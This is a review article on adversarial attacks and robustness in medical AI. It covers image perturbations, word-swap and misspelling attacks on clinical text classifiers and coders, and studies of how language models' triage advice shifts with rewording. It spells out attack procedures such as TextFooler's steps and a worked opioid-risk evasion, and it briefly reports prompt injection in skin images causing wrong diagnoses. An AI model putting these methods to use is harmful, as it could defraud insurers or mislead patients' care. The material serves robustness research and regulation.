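Software may catch some of these attacks even where people can't. Earlier research, summarized in *LatAtk*, found that smaller changes can fool a classifier on medical images than on everyday photographs, but the altered images are easy to detect because the noise extends far beyond the diseased area. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports very high detection rates for a method that slightly alters each X-ray or scan and checks how much the classifier's output changes. It also concludes that attackers cannot adapt to the method. Defensive distillation once looked just as secure, so people trying to break the new method need to test that claim. Attackers are also changing their methods. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that ordinary adversarial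 noise can contain fine patterns that neither bodies nor scanners produce, and uses an image generator instead.

Prompt injection, a much cruder attack than an adversarial perturbation, also works on skin images. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that inserted instructions made three leading chat models give the wrong diagnosis while their descriptions of the image stayed largely the same. An attacker may therefore not need to compute any noise.

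### Regulators and real attacks

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance on devices that use AI. The National Law Review reports that the draft lists security threats specific to these devices, such as data poisoning. According to the security company Blue Goat Cyber, the list also includes evasion, which means fooling a finished model with altered inputs. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) is final but covers device security in general. Its recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, so it does not require anyone to store a fingerprint of each image.

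The guidance still has some force because manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell many devices. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including some that never connect to the internet. Its examples concern poisoned training data and access to personal data rather than altered images.

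The FDA may have no authority over insurers' use of classifiers, the use that worried Finlayson and his co-authors most. Its authority over software covers only what legally counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the law excludes software for administrative support at a health care facility. This exclusion does not mention insurers, but a classifier that only helps an insurer decide whether to pay might also fall outside the definition.

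In 2019 Finlayson and his co-authors knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and there still appears to be no public record of one on a medical image outside research. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that attackers could break into scanners, hospital image archives or cloud storage. Anyone with such access could also delete or swap images without using machine learning. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a reviewer would have little reason to suspect invisible noise in a borderline image, and an investigator without a fingerprint of the original file would have nothing to compare the image with.

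## Synonyms and spelling errors in clinical notes

In the *Science* article that showed the altered mole, Finlayson and colleagues also describe a hypothetical program that rates opioid risk from clinical notes. It rates a note that mentions "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse" as high risk, but the rating falls to low when "lumbago" replaces "back pain" and "dependence" replaces "abuse". They did not test this example in an experiment. They cite *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) for the idea that synonyms can have such an effect, and its tests used film reviews and online comments.

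They also describe a doctor who might want this result. American insurers had begun to refuse opioid prescriptions based on computed risk scores. A doctor who was certain that a patient needed the drug could type in phrases that an algorithm had selected to get the prescription approved.

"Lumbago" is an old word for pain in the lower back. It is slightly narrower than "back pain", but few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the change in wording. Alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence differ more. Until 2013, dependence was the more serious diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, with symptoms such as tolerance and withdrawal, and doctors diagnosed abuse only in patients who did not meet the criteria for dependence. The manual then merged the two into "alcohol use disorder", but American diagnosis codes still separate them.

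There seems to be no study of how clinicians judge this pair. A clinician who noticed the second swap would probably rate the patient's risk as the same or higher, so a program that lowers it is wrong either way. For a program that outputs only "high" or "low", the swaps therefore plausibly meet the third condition, that people still assign the input to the same category. They don't meet it for a program that assigns ICD codes, because abuse and dependence have different codes, as did lumbago and unspecified backache in the ninth edition. Such a program might be correct to change its output.

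### Why words need a different search

An attacker can make a pixel 1% darker, but no word lies 1% of the way from "abuse" to "dependence". Language models convert each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker with access to the model can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "abuse" usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker then has to move to the nearest real word, which may affect the model quite differently from the original step.

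TextBugger tried this with the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example. The method succeeded in 25% to 41% of cases against three classifiers of film reviews. TextBugger's own search, which tries real words and misspellings, succeeded in 80% to 95%.

Trying every combination of word substitutions is also impractical. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 50 possible substitutes, there are about 30 billion ways to change four of the words. Most attacks therefore change one word at a time and keep the changes that help shift the model's output.

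The attacker also has to preserve the meaning of the text, which a single changed word can reverse. A substitute that is close to the original word in an embedding may not preserve it, because embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do. TextBugger reports that "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some sets of embeddings.

### Flipping letters

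Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without leaving the alphabet. Their target was a classifier that takes in text letter by letter. It represents each letter as a row of switches, one for every symbol in the alphabet, with only one switch on. Changing the letter a to the letter b turns one switch off and another on, so the estimated change in the loss is

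∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the two switches. A 200-letter text with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-letter changes, and one gradient gives an estimate for all of them. The estimates are rough, because turning a switch fully on is a large step. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising versions of the text, computes a new gradient for each and continues from there.

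In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the Soweto township switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When the attack could change up to 10% of the letters, it made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the news items, even when only errors with at least 90% confidence counted as successes.

The method did much worse with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two replacements per film review, and each new word had to have a very similar embedding to the original and be the same part of speech. They managed to change the classifier's output for only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier label a negative review as positive.

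### Misspellings and synonyms without the gradient

TextBugger can work without access to the model's internals if the model returns a confidence score. To find the most influential word, the attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct category falls. The attacker then tries five changes to that word and keeps the one that lowers the score most. For "foolish", the five might be "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" (with a zero) and "silly".

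TextBugger attacked commercial services that rate text as positive or negative. On long film reviews, the attack succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services and 70.1% of the time against Google's. It changed only 1.2% of the words to fool Amazon's service, though that service had classified just 75.3% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The companies replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions, and these results are weak evidence about the services they sell today.

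Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used only synonyms. Their method, TextFooler, works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure its influence, which is usually the score for the correct category with the word minus the score without it.
2. Take the most influential word, skipping words such as "the" and "none".
3. List up to 50 words with similar embeddings, from a set of embeddings designed to bring synonyms together.
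4. Remove those with a different part of speech, and those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much according to a separate model.
5. Try the rest. If any of them changes the output, use the one that preserves the meaning best and stop.
6. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct score most, and go on to the next word.

The main target was BERT, a Google language model that researchers had adapted to many kinds of text classification. Changing about one word in six cut its accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed just as many words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from the choice of which words to change.

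TextFooler's far higher success rate than word-level HotFlip is probably due largely to its looser limits on similarity and on the number of words changed. Those limits also let mistakes through, although human raters gave most of the altered sentences their original label. Jin and colleagues list some of the failures, such as "One man shows the ransom money" becoming "One man testify the ransom money". Replacing "kid" with "girl" rarely matters in a film review, but it matters when the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid is running" does not imply that a girl is.

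*BERT-ATTACK*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), takes the substitutes from BERT itself, which can suggest words that fit the rest of the sentence.

### The search applied to the lumbago sentence

Suppose the program gives each note a score between 0 and 1 and rates the patient as high-risk if the score is 0.5 or higher. The scores below are invented, and the search treats "back pain" as a single word. The program scores the original sentence 0.82.

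| Change tried | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Delete "abuse" | 0.55 |
| Delete "back pain" | 0.64 |
| Delete "chronic" | 0.76 |
| Delete "history" | 0.81 |
| Replace "abuse" with "misuse" | 0.74 |
| Replace "abuse" with "dependence" | 0.58 |
| Keep "dependence", replace "back pain" with "backache" | 0.55 |
| Keep "dependence", replace "back pain" with "sore back" | 0.53 |
| Keep "dependence", replace "back pain" with "lumbago" | 0.41 |

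Deleting "abuse" lowers the score most, so the search starts there. The list of similar words might also include "mistreatment", but "alcohol mistreatment" should fail the check on meaning. Neither remaining substitute brings the score below 0.5, so the search keeps the one that lowers it more, "dependence", and moves on to "back pain". Replacing that with "lumbago" changes the rating to low, and the search stops after ten queries, including the one for the original sentence.

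Replacing "abuse" with "dependence" would probably pass the check on meaning because the two words occur in much the same sentences. The check measures similarity in general use and doesn't include psychiatric criteria. To find words that are equivalent in a clinical note, an attacker needs a medical vocabulary or a clinician. The attacker can also misspell the original words instead of replacing them.

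### Typing errors in discharge summaries

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) uses misspellings as its perturbation. When a patient leaves an American hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and a trained coder picks the ICD codes for the diagnoses and procedures. Coding takes about 25 to 43 minutes per patient, so researchers have long tried to automate it.

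Raja and Tuwani used summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They kept only the 50 most frequent codes because they considered rare codes too easy to attack. A model sees few examples of a rare code and may depend on one or two keywords, so they thought adding or removing a keyword would be enough. They trained a convolutional network, which looks for short, informative phrases anywhere in the text, on 8,067 summaries and attacked it on 1,725 others, which averaged about 1,400 words.

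In each round, the white-box attack computed the gradient for every word, chose the word with the largest gradient and generated every possible typing error of four kinds: an extra letter, a missing letter, two swapped letters, or a letter replaced by one next to it on the keyboard. It kept the most harmful error, then repeated the process on a different word, for 10, 20 or 30 rounds. For comparison, Raja and Tuwani ran a version that picked the words at random.

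They measured harm by top-five precision, the share of the model's five highest-ranked codes that the human coders had also assigned.

| How the attack chose the words | No errors | Errors in 10 words | Errors in 20 words | Errors in 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

Before the attack, an average of about 3.1 of the five codes were correct. After the attack introduced errors in 30 words, roughly 2% of the text, the average fell to 1.9. Errors in 30 randomly chosen words reduced it by less than a quarter as much.

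Raja and Tuwani treat the random version as a stand-in for natural typing errors and conclude that the model is fairly robust to them. Natural errors are probably even less harmful, because the random version still used the most damaging misspelling of each word, and a tired doctor's typos aren't selected that way.

In one summary about a heart bypass patient, the attack introduced misspellings such as "hyperlipiddemia", "axiety", "hypertnesion" and "migranes". Before the attack, the model's top five codes were all correct, including those for the bypass and high blood pressure. After the attack misspelled 20 words, only the code for the heart-lung machine was correct. The other four, which were wrong, were for tube feeding, a blood transfusion, an ultrasound of the heart and an irregular heartbeat.

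### How a misspelling removes a word

"Hypertnesion" does so much damage because the network treats it as an unknown word. Before training, Raja and Tuwani replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single marker for unknown words. Each remaining word, including "hypertension", has its own embedding. All unknown words share one, so "hypertnesion" has the same embedding as any meaningless string of letters, and the typing error has almost the same effect as deleting the word.

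An attacker can choose from many misspellings, because a model's dictionary contains a tiny fraction of the roughly 95 quadrillion possible 12-letter strings. Sometimes a typing error produces another known word, such as "fees" when the attack changed "tube feeds" to "ttube fees".

A model that reads text letter by letter has no unknown words, but it can confuse a misspelled word with a different one. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their classifier represented "loral", a misspelling of "local", as most similar to "moral" and "coral".

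Most newer models split text into pieces, which may be whole words or parts of words. A familiar word such as "hypertension" might be one or two pieces, while a misspelled version splits into several that rarely occur together. Raja and Tuwani expected typing errors to cause trouble for these models too. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares methods for splitting text, confirms that one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. It also finds that such errors tend to affect methods that keep whole words together more than those that use smaller pieces throughout.

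### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment tested one network, whose design was already several years old, and the attacker had full access to it. The search was also crude because it relied on top-five precision, which for a single summary can only take values such as 0.4 or 0.6. Most typing errors would leave this score unchanged, so the search could not use it to identify the errors that had moved a code closer to dropping out of the top five. Carlini and Wagner had solved the same problem for images by replacing the label with a quantity that changes smoothly. A better search might lower precision further with the same 30 errors.

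Some attacks improved the model's predictions, raising top-five precision from 0.2 to 0.8 in one summary and from 0.4 to 1.0 in another. This happened because the method had to alter a word in every round, even when no available error would make the predictions worse. Raja and Tuwani say a simple modification would prevent this, but they ran out of time to implement it.

They also had no human readers check the altered summaries. Most of the published examples are easy to read, but clinical notes are full of abbreviations, and one wrong letter can turn one abbreviation into another. In one summary the attack changed "tfs", short for tube feeds, to "tfts", which doctors commonly use for thyroid function tests. In another, it changed "cabg", a coronary bypass, to "cbg", which can stand for capillary blood glucose. A careful reader could probably work out the intended meaning from the surrounding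 words.

Finally, the attack was untargeted. It made the codes wrong but not more expensive, and a hospital could lose money if the code for a bypass operation went missing. Someone committing fraud would want a particular code to appear, which is harder to achieve, and Raja and Tuwani did not try it.

### Medical names and their synonyms

In the same year, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues tested versions of BERT trained on medical text (*On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, 2020). One task was to find the names of chemicals and diseases in summaries of research papers. The researchers altered the medical terms by fixed rules rather than searching for the most damaging change. They swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or substituted a related term from a medical vocabulary.

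The table gives F1 scores for the version of BERT trained on both research abstracts and hospital notes. The F1 score is 1 if the model finds every name and marks nothing else. "Retrained" means the model was also trained on text altered in the same way.

| Test text | Chemicals | Chemicals, retrained | Diseases | Diseases, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.894 | 0.887–0.891 | 0.828 | 0.805–0.835 |
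| Synonyms | 0.741 | 0.880 | 0.345 | 0.808 |
| Wrong key | 0.578 | 0.822 | 0.360 | 0.704 |
| Swapped letters | 0.728 | 0.638 | 0.467 | 0.741 |

The large drops are less surprising given that the changes were made to the names the model had to find. Retraining helped in most cases but made the model worse at finding chemical names with swapped letters.

A second task was to rate how similar two medical sentences are. Substituting synonyms slightly raised the model's agreement with human ratings, from 0.832 to 0.844. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the new terms happened to make some pairs of sentences more alike. Retraining lowered agreement on unaltered sentences to between 0.615 and 0.741, depending on the kind of change.

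Some of the synonyms were also doubtful. In one example, "warfarin", a blood thinner, became "potassium warfarin", one salt of the drug.

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) combines medical synonyms with a search, making it the closest real counterpart to the lumbago example. The task was to decide whether a sentence reports a drug side effect. Like TextFooler, the attack ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the model's output, but it first marks the names of drugs and diseases so that it can replace a whole phrase with a synonym from a medical database. BERT supplies substitutes for ordinary words. If no synonym changes the output, the attack tries misspellings and then writes numbers out as words.

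One sentence described a patient who developed severe muscle damage while taking clozapine for schizophrenia. When the attack changed "clozapine" to "clozapinum" and "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox", the model no longer detected a side effect. "Dementia praecox" is a historical name for schizophrenia that, like "lumbago", most doctors would understand but few would write today. It probably appears much less often in training data than the modern term.

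The attack lowered the accuracy of ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for hospital notes, from 81% to 50% on sentences from medical reports by changing 19% of the words. It lowered the accuracy of BioBERT, a version for research papers, from 87% to 45% by changing only 7%. The task has two possible answers, so both models ended up no more accurate than random guessing.

Larger tests have produced similar results. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, ran HotFlip, TextBugger, TextFooler and another misspelling attack against four medical versions of BERT on five tasks. Attacks that changed letters lowered performance by 21 percentage points on average, and those that changed words lowered it by 18.9. Training on altered text recovered 11.3 points on average.

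### Coding software since 2020

Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on an ICD coder since Raja and Tuwani, although large language models now do some medical coding. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for billing doctors' visits that Oracle Health, a supplier of medical records software, has put into use. *Metamorphic Testing for Robustness and Fairness Evaluation* (2025) examines ICD coders built on language models. Metamorphic testing changes an input in ways that should have a predictable effect on the output and checks whether they do, but it doesn't require a search for the most damaging change.

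Newer models cope better with random errors. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that even a few misspellings harm BERT's performance, while *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 came close to human readers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) put typing errors into a fifth of the characters, far more than Raja and Tuwani did. Across three kinds of text, these errors changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% for a 4-billion-parameter version of it and 6.0% for a different model with 9 billion. When the task was to sort patients by urgency from written descriptions, even the smallest model changed at most 3% of its decisions, because the descriptions contained several clues that supported the same decision.

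Those results suggest that natural typing errors are fairly harmless, but they don't show how the same models would respond to deliberately chosen errors. Raja and Tuwani's network also withstood random errors fairly well.

Some developers train their coding models to resist such changes. *Graph Inference Towards ICD Coding* (2026) trains a model with small, damaging shifts to its word embeddings. Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier compared this method with training on text that contained actual letter changes. The HotFlip attack succeeded 98% of the time against their ordinary news classifier, 87% after training with shifted embeddings and 69% after training with altered letters. Training with shifted embeddings may therefore protect a coding model less against misspellings than training on misspelled notes would.

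Human coders are another safeguard. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes coding as still mostly manual, and *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) recommends its own model as an assistant to human coders, not a replacement. A coder who reads the note will understand "hypertnesion", but one who only glances at the suggested codes may not notice that high blood pressure is missing.

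An outsider would also need to query the coder many times. TextFooler sent between 3,300 and 4,400 queries per article when attacking news articles that averaged 885 words, and discharge summaries are longer. A doctor who files one note per patient cannot send that many queries without a copy of the software or a similar model to practise on. A similar model is less helpful for attacks on text than for attacks on images. In Jin and colleagues' tests, film reviews altered to fool one classifier fooled a different one only 10% to 25% of the time, although the rate for pairs of short sentences was 32% to 51%.

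## Language models that read patient messages and records

Misspellings such as "hypertnesion" caused errors in Raja and Tuwani's coding network, but a large language model can usually infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence. Hospitals now use such models to draft notes and sort patients' messages by urgency, and many people describe their symptoms directly to a chatbot, so it matters whether the advice still depends on how someone writes.

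Most studies of this question involve no attacker. Researchers rewrite a message by a fixed rule, such as putting it all in capitals, and count how often the model's answer changes. This shows how often an ordinary patient might get different advice because of style. Researchers can use a search like TextFooler's to learn what somebody could achieve on purpose. Strictly speaking, only the search produces adversarial perturbations, because the fixed rule wasn't chosen to make the output wrong.

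Still, if ordinary rewording sometimes changes a model's answer, a rewording that does so is easy to find by searching. Suppose 3% of harmless rewordings change the answer to a message. A patient who writes once has a 3% chance of getting the changed answer, but someone who can first try 50 rewordings on the model has a chance of 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, of finding one that changes it, assuming the rewordings are independent. In practice, the answer to a clear-cut case might stay the same for all 50, while the answer to a borderline one might change on the first attempt.

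### Nine ways to rewrite a message

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 61 messages from fictional cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The team left out cases where the patient's gender matters medically, such as prostate cancer.

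The researchers altered each message in nine ways. They used simple rules to produce five of the versions: all capitals, all lower case, exclamation marks in place of full stops, typing errors in 3% of the characters, and stray spaces or line breaks. Llama-3-8B, the smaller Llama model, wrote the other four, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the tone uncertain or "colourful". For example, "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colourful one.

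Each model wrote a free-text reply. Llama-3-8B then extracted the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in to see someone, and whether they should have a test, referral or other medical resource.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different advice each time. The team measured how often the advice changed when they repeated the original message, and subtracted that rate from the rate for altered messages. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages. The last column shows the increase in cases where a model wrongly switched to advising home care, judged by doctors' answers to the original messages.

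| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Test or referral advice changed | Wrong switch to home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
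| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The rows for capitals and lower case are the most convincing, because capitalisation clearly doesn't change the patient's condition. A colourful tone has a larger effect, but this result is more open to dispute, since a doctor might reasonably take "Oh god" as a sign of distress.

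Switches towards home care rose by an average of 4.6 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the figures in the first column include changes in both directions.

Overall accuracy on these messages barely changed, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed the extra errors. When the text contained extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

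In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases, some as written descriptions and some as conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient. Each of seven changes lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. On average, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on written cases and 7.6 in conversations of several turns, which doesn't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

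A check with the randomness switched off is harder to use. The team reports that about 24% of recommendations changed, but also lists 24% for the unaltered messages, where the figure should be zero.

### The same cases, read by people

Those experiments did not show whether people would have changed their advice too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave altered cases to 36 American medical students and four models. The dataset contains 800 texts made from 200 original cases. Half the cases were patients' messages, which the team altered in gender or tone. The other half were exam-style descriptions, which GPT-4 turned into conversations and then into summaries of those conversations. Three students read each text, and no student read two versions of the same case.

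The team concludes that changes of gender and tone affect models more than people. Their evidence is the mutual information between the answer to the original, a, and the answer to the altered version, b:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. MI is high when the first answer predicts the second well, and the students had higher MI for nearly every question and change.

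MI is a seriously flawed measure here because it also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that answers "no" to every message gives perfectly consistent answers, yet its MI is zero. MI can reach 1 bit when answers are split evenly between yes and no, but only about 0.14 bits when 2% of answers are "yes". The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low however stable they were.

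Other figures suggest that tone affected the students' answers considerably. On the cancer messages, the majority of students agreed with the majority of models about home care in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the colourful ones. Since the models hardly ever recommended home care for these patients, most of that change must have come from the students. They had some reason to answer differently, because the colourful rewriting changed some of the content as well as the tone. It lengthened the average cancer case from 108 words to 159. One patient had felt lightheaded and asked how to feel better. In the colourful version, the patient was also "seriously worried" and asked about going to the emergency room.

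The summaries had the opposite effect. Students who read a summary recommended home care over 30% more often than those who read the original description, and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' recommendations stayed much the same. The models' consistency is not necessarily an advantage. A summary could include only what the AI doctor had asked about, and one published example left out the patient's age. A reader may be right to give different advice when information is missing, and a model that gives the same advice may have missed the omission.

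Gourabathina and a different team repeated the comparison more carefully in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using ten qualified doctors with an average of 12 years' experience. GPT-4o made much lighter edits, such as "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original. The team also analysed separately the cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same after the edit, to exclude edits that might have altered the case. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over two changes of gender and two of tone.

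| Who answered | Home care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The doctors' answers held steady largely because the team selected cases in which the majority answer had not changed, so the real finding is the models' losses. One of the DeepSeek figures is probably a misprint, since the three average 10.9 points while the stated overall loss is 14.2. MedGemma, Google's medical model, held fairly steady but started with the lowest accuracy, 74%, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. As the team acknowledges, an unchanged binary answer doesn't prove that an edit left the case clinically identical.

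Altered messages led to less care in the 2025 study, but in *Sense and Sensitivity* the models recommended more unnecessary care than the doctors did, and the edits often made this worse. The two studies used different models and asked the questions differently, so neither pattern looks like a general rule.

### Brand names and generic names

Drug names provide a cleaner test, because a brand name and its generic equivalent refer to the same active ingredient. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 multiple-choice questions from the medical exam collections MedQA and MedMCQA. Doctors reviewed the altered questions and removed any that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous.

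Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the stronger open models of the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, while commercial models generally lost less. Unfamiliarity with the drug names does not explain the drop, since the larger models matched brands to generics correctly more than 97% of the time when asked directly.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized exam questions, which mostly use generic names. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found overlapping passages for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. If memorization made models fragile, scores should have dropped more on MedQA, but they dropped more on MedMCQA. A model might know a question so well that it recognizes it even with a different drug name, though this is a guess. The score of a model trained only on Dolma didn't drop on MedQA, but it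 was just 31% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

A later study, Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), suggests another explanation. It reports that Olmo 3, an open model, often infers what a drug does from part of its name, such as the ending "-olol". For 51–59% of the drugs tested, the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge, and for another 12–18% it seemed to rely on such word parts. Brand names usually lack these endings, so swapping in a brand name may remove a clue that a model depends on. The study did not repeat the swap, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on the leading models of late 2026.

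### Where rewording made little difference

*BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. It gave four models recent drug labels, trial reports and clinical guidelines and asked questions about them, adding small typing errors to the questions in one test. It scored each answer with a loose form of the F1 score, which measures the answer's overlap with the correct one. Of the 12 combinations of model and document type, 8 had exactly the same score with the errors as without. Only Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, lost more than 0.01, dropping from 0.57 to 0.51 on trial reports and from 0.84 to 0.79 on guidelines.

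The errors were in the question, and the document that contained the answer had none. In *The Medium is the Message*, the errors were in the patient's own account, roughly one every six or seven words. Unlike finding the maximum dose on a drug label, deciding whether a patient should stay at home also requires judgement, so a small change can alter the answer in a borderline case.

Paraphrasing the questions changed scores more, but did not always lower them. The score of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 0.91 to 0.825 on drug labels but rose from 0.42 to 0.47 on trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on guidelines. Bhattarai and colleagues conclude that misspellings affect models less than rewording does. Part of the variation may come from the scoring, since an answer can lose marks for using different words from the reference. Some of the smaller changes may also be chance,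 since Bhattarai and colleagues give no error margins.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested rewording in whole hospital records. They inserted copies of earlier passages into the notes from 300 hospital stays, and these copies made up as much as half of the final record. The model Qwen3.8-27B then reworded the copies without changing the findings. Google's Gemma 4 summarized both versions of each record, and the team compared the summaries with the one the patient's doctor had written.

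Rewording changed the main measure of similarity to the doctor's summary by at most 0.07 percentage points. Across eight measures and three amounts of inserted text, 2 of 24 comparisons showed a detectable difference, about as many as chance alone would produce.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. Gemma could still read the original notes, because Qwen had rewritten only the copies. The measures also score a summary as a whole, so they can miss a single important error, as the team's other experiment showed.

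### An added diagnosis

In that experiment, Liu and colleagues picked a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record. Qwen reworded one passage of a note to make a comparison version, then made a second version by adding the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an unconfirmed possibility, typically in about 16 extra words. Six models summarized both versions, and the team counted how often the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the version with the added diagnosis.

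The rate ranged from 5.8% to 31.2%, depending on the model, for diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness, and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do. The summaries almost always presented the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. Measures of overall quality barely reflected the difference.

Adding sixteen words to a long record is a tiny change, but it isn't label-preserving. A person who reads that doctors have not ruled out a blood clot in the lung will also think that a clot is possible, so human judgement changes with the text and the third condition fails. The instructions also required the models to repeat any uncertain finding with the same degree of uncertainty. A model that carried the diagnosis forward was doing what a careful assistant should do with a false record. This may be why the two models whose summaries of the original records were rated most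 accurate also repeated the added diagnoses most often.

The added diagnoses could still harm patients. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses lacked support in the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The remedy is to check who wrote each part of the record. Training a model to ignore small changes would be wrong, because the same 16 words might be true and urgent in another patient's notes.

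### Products and models of 2026

Most of these experiments used old or small models, but a few tests in 2026 used newer ones. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the health service that OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

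According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the patient's race and gender made no significant difference to ChatGPT's triage. When family or friends played down the symptoms, however, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. For example, a 10% chance of such a shift would rise to about 57%.

A relative's remark that "it's probably nothing" is hard to classify because it doesn't change the symptoms, but a doctor might give some weight to the opinion of someone who can see the patient. If the patient clearly has an emergency, though, the remark shouldn't change the advice.

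*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) disputes the headline figure. The test made the service choose one of four letters and discouraged it from asking questions or drawing on its own knowledge, which is not how people use a health chatbot. The researchers tried 17 scenarios on five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attribute the failures to the exam format. If they are right, the instructions around a message can affect the answer more than the message's wording does. The objection also applies to the yes-or-no questions in MedPerturb and *Sense and Sensitivity*.

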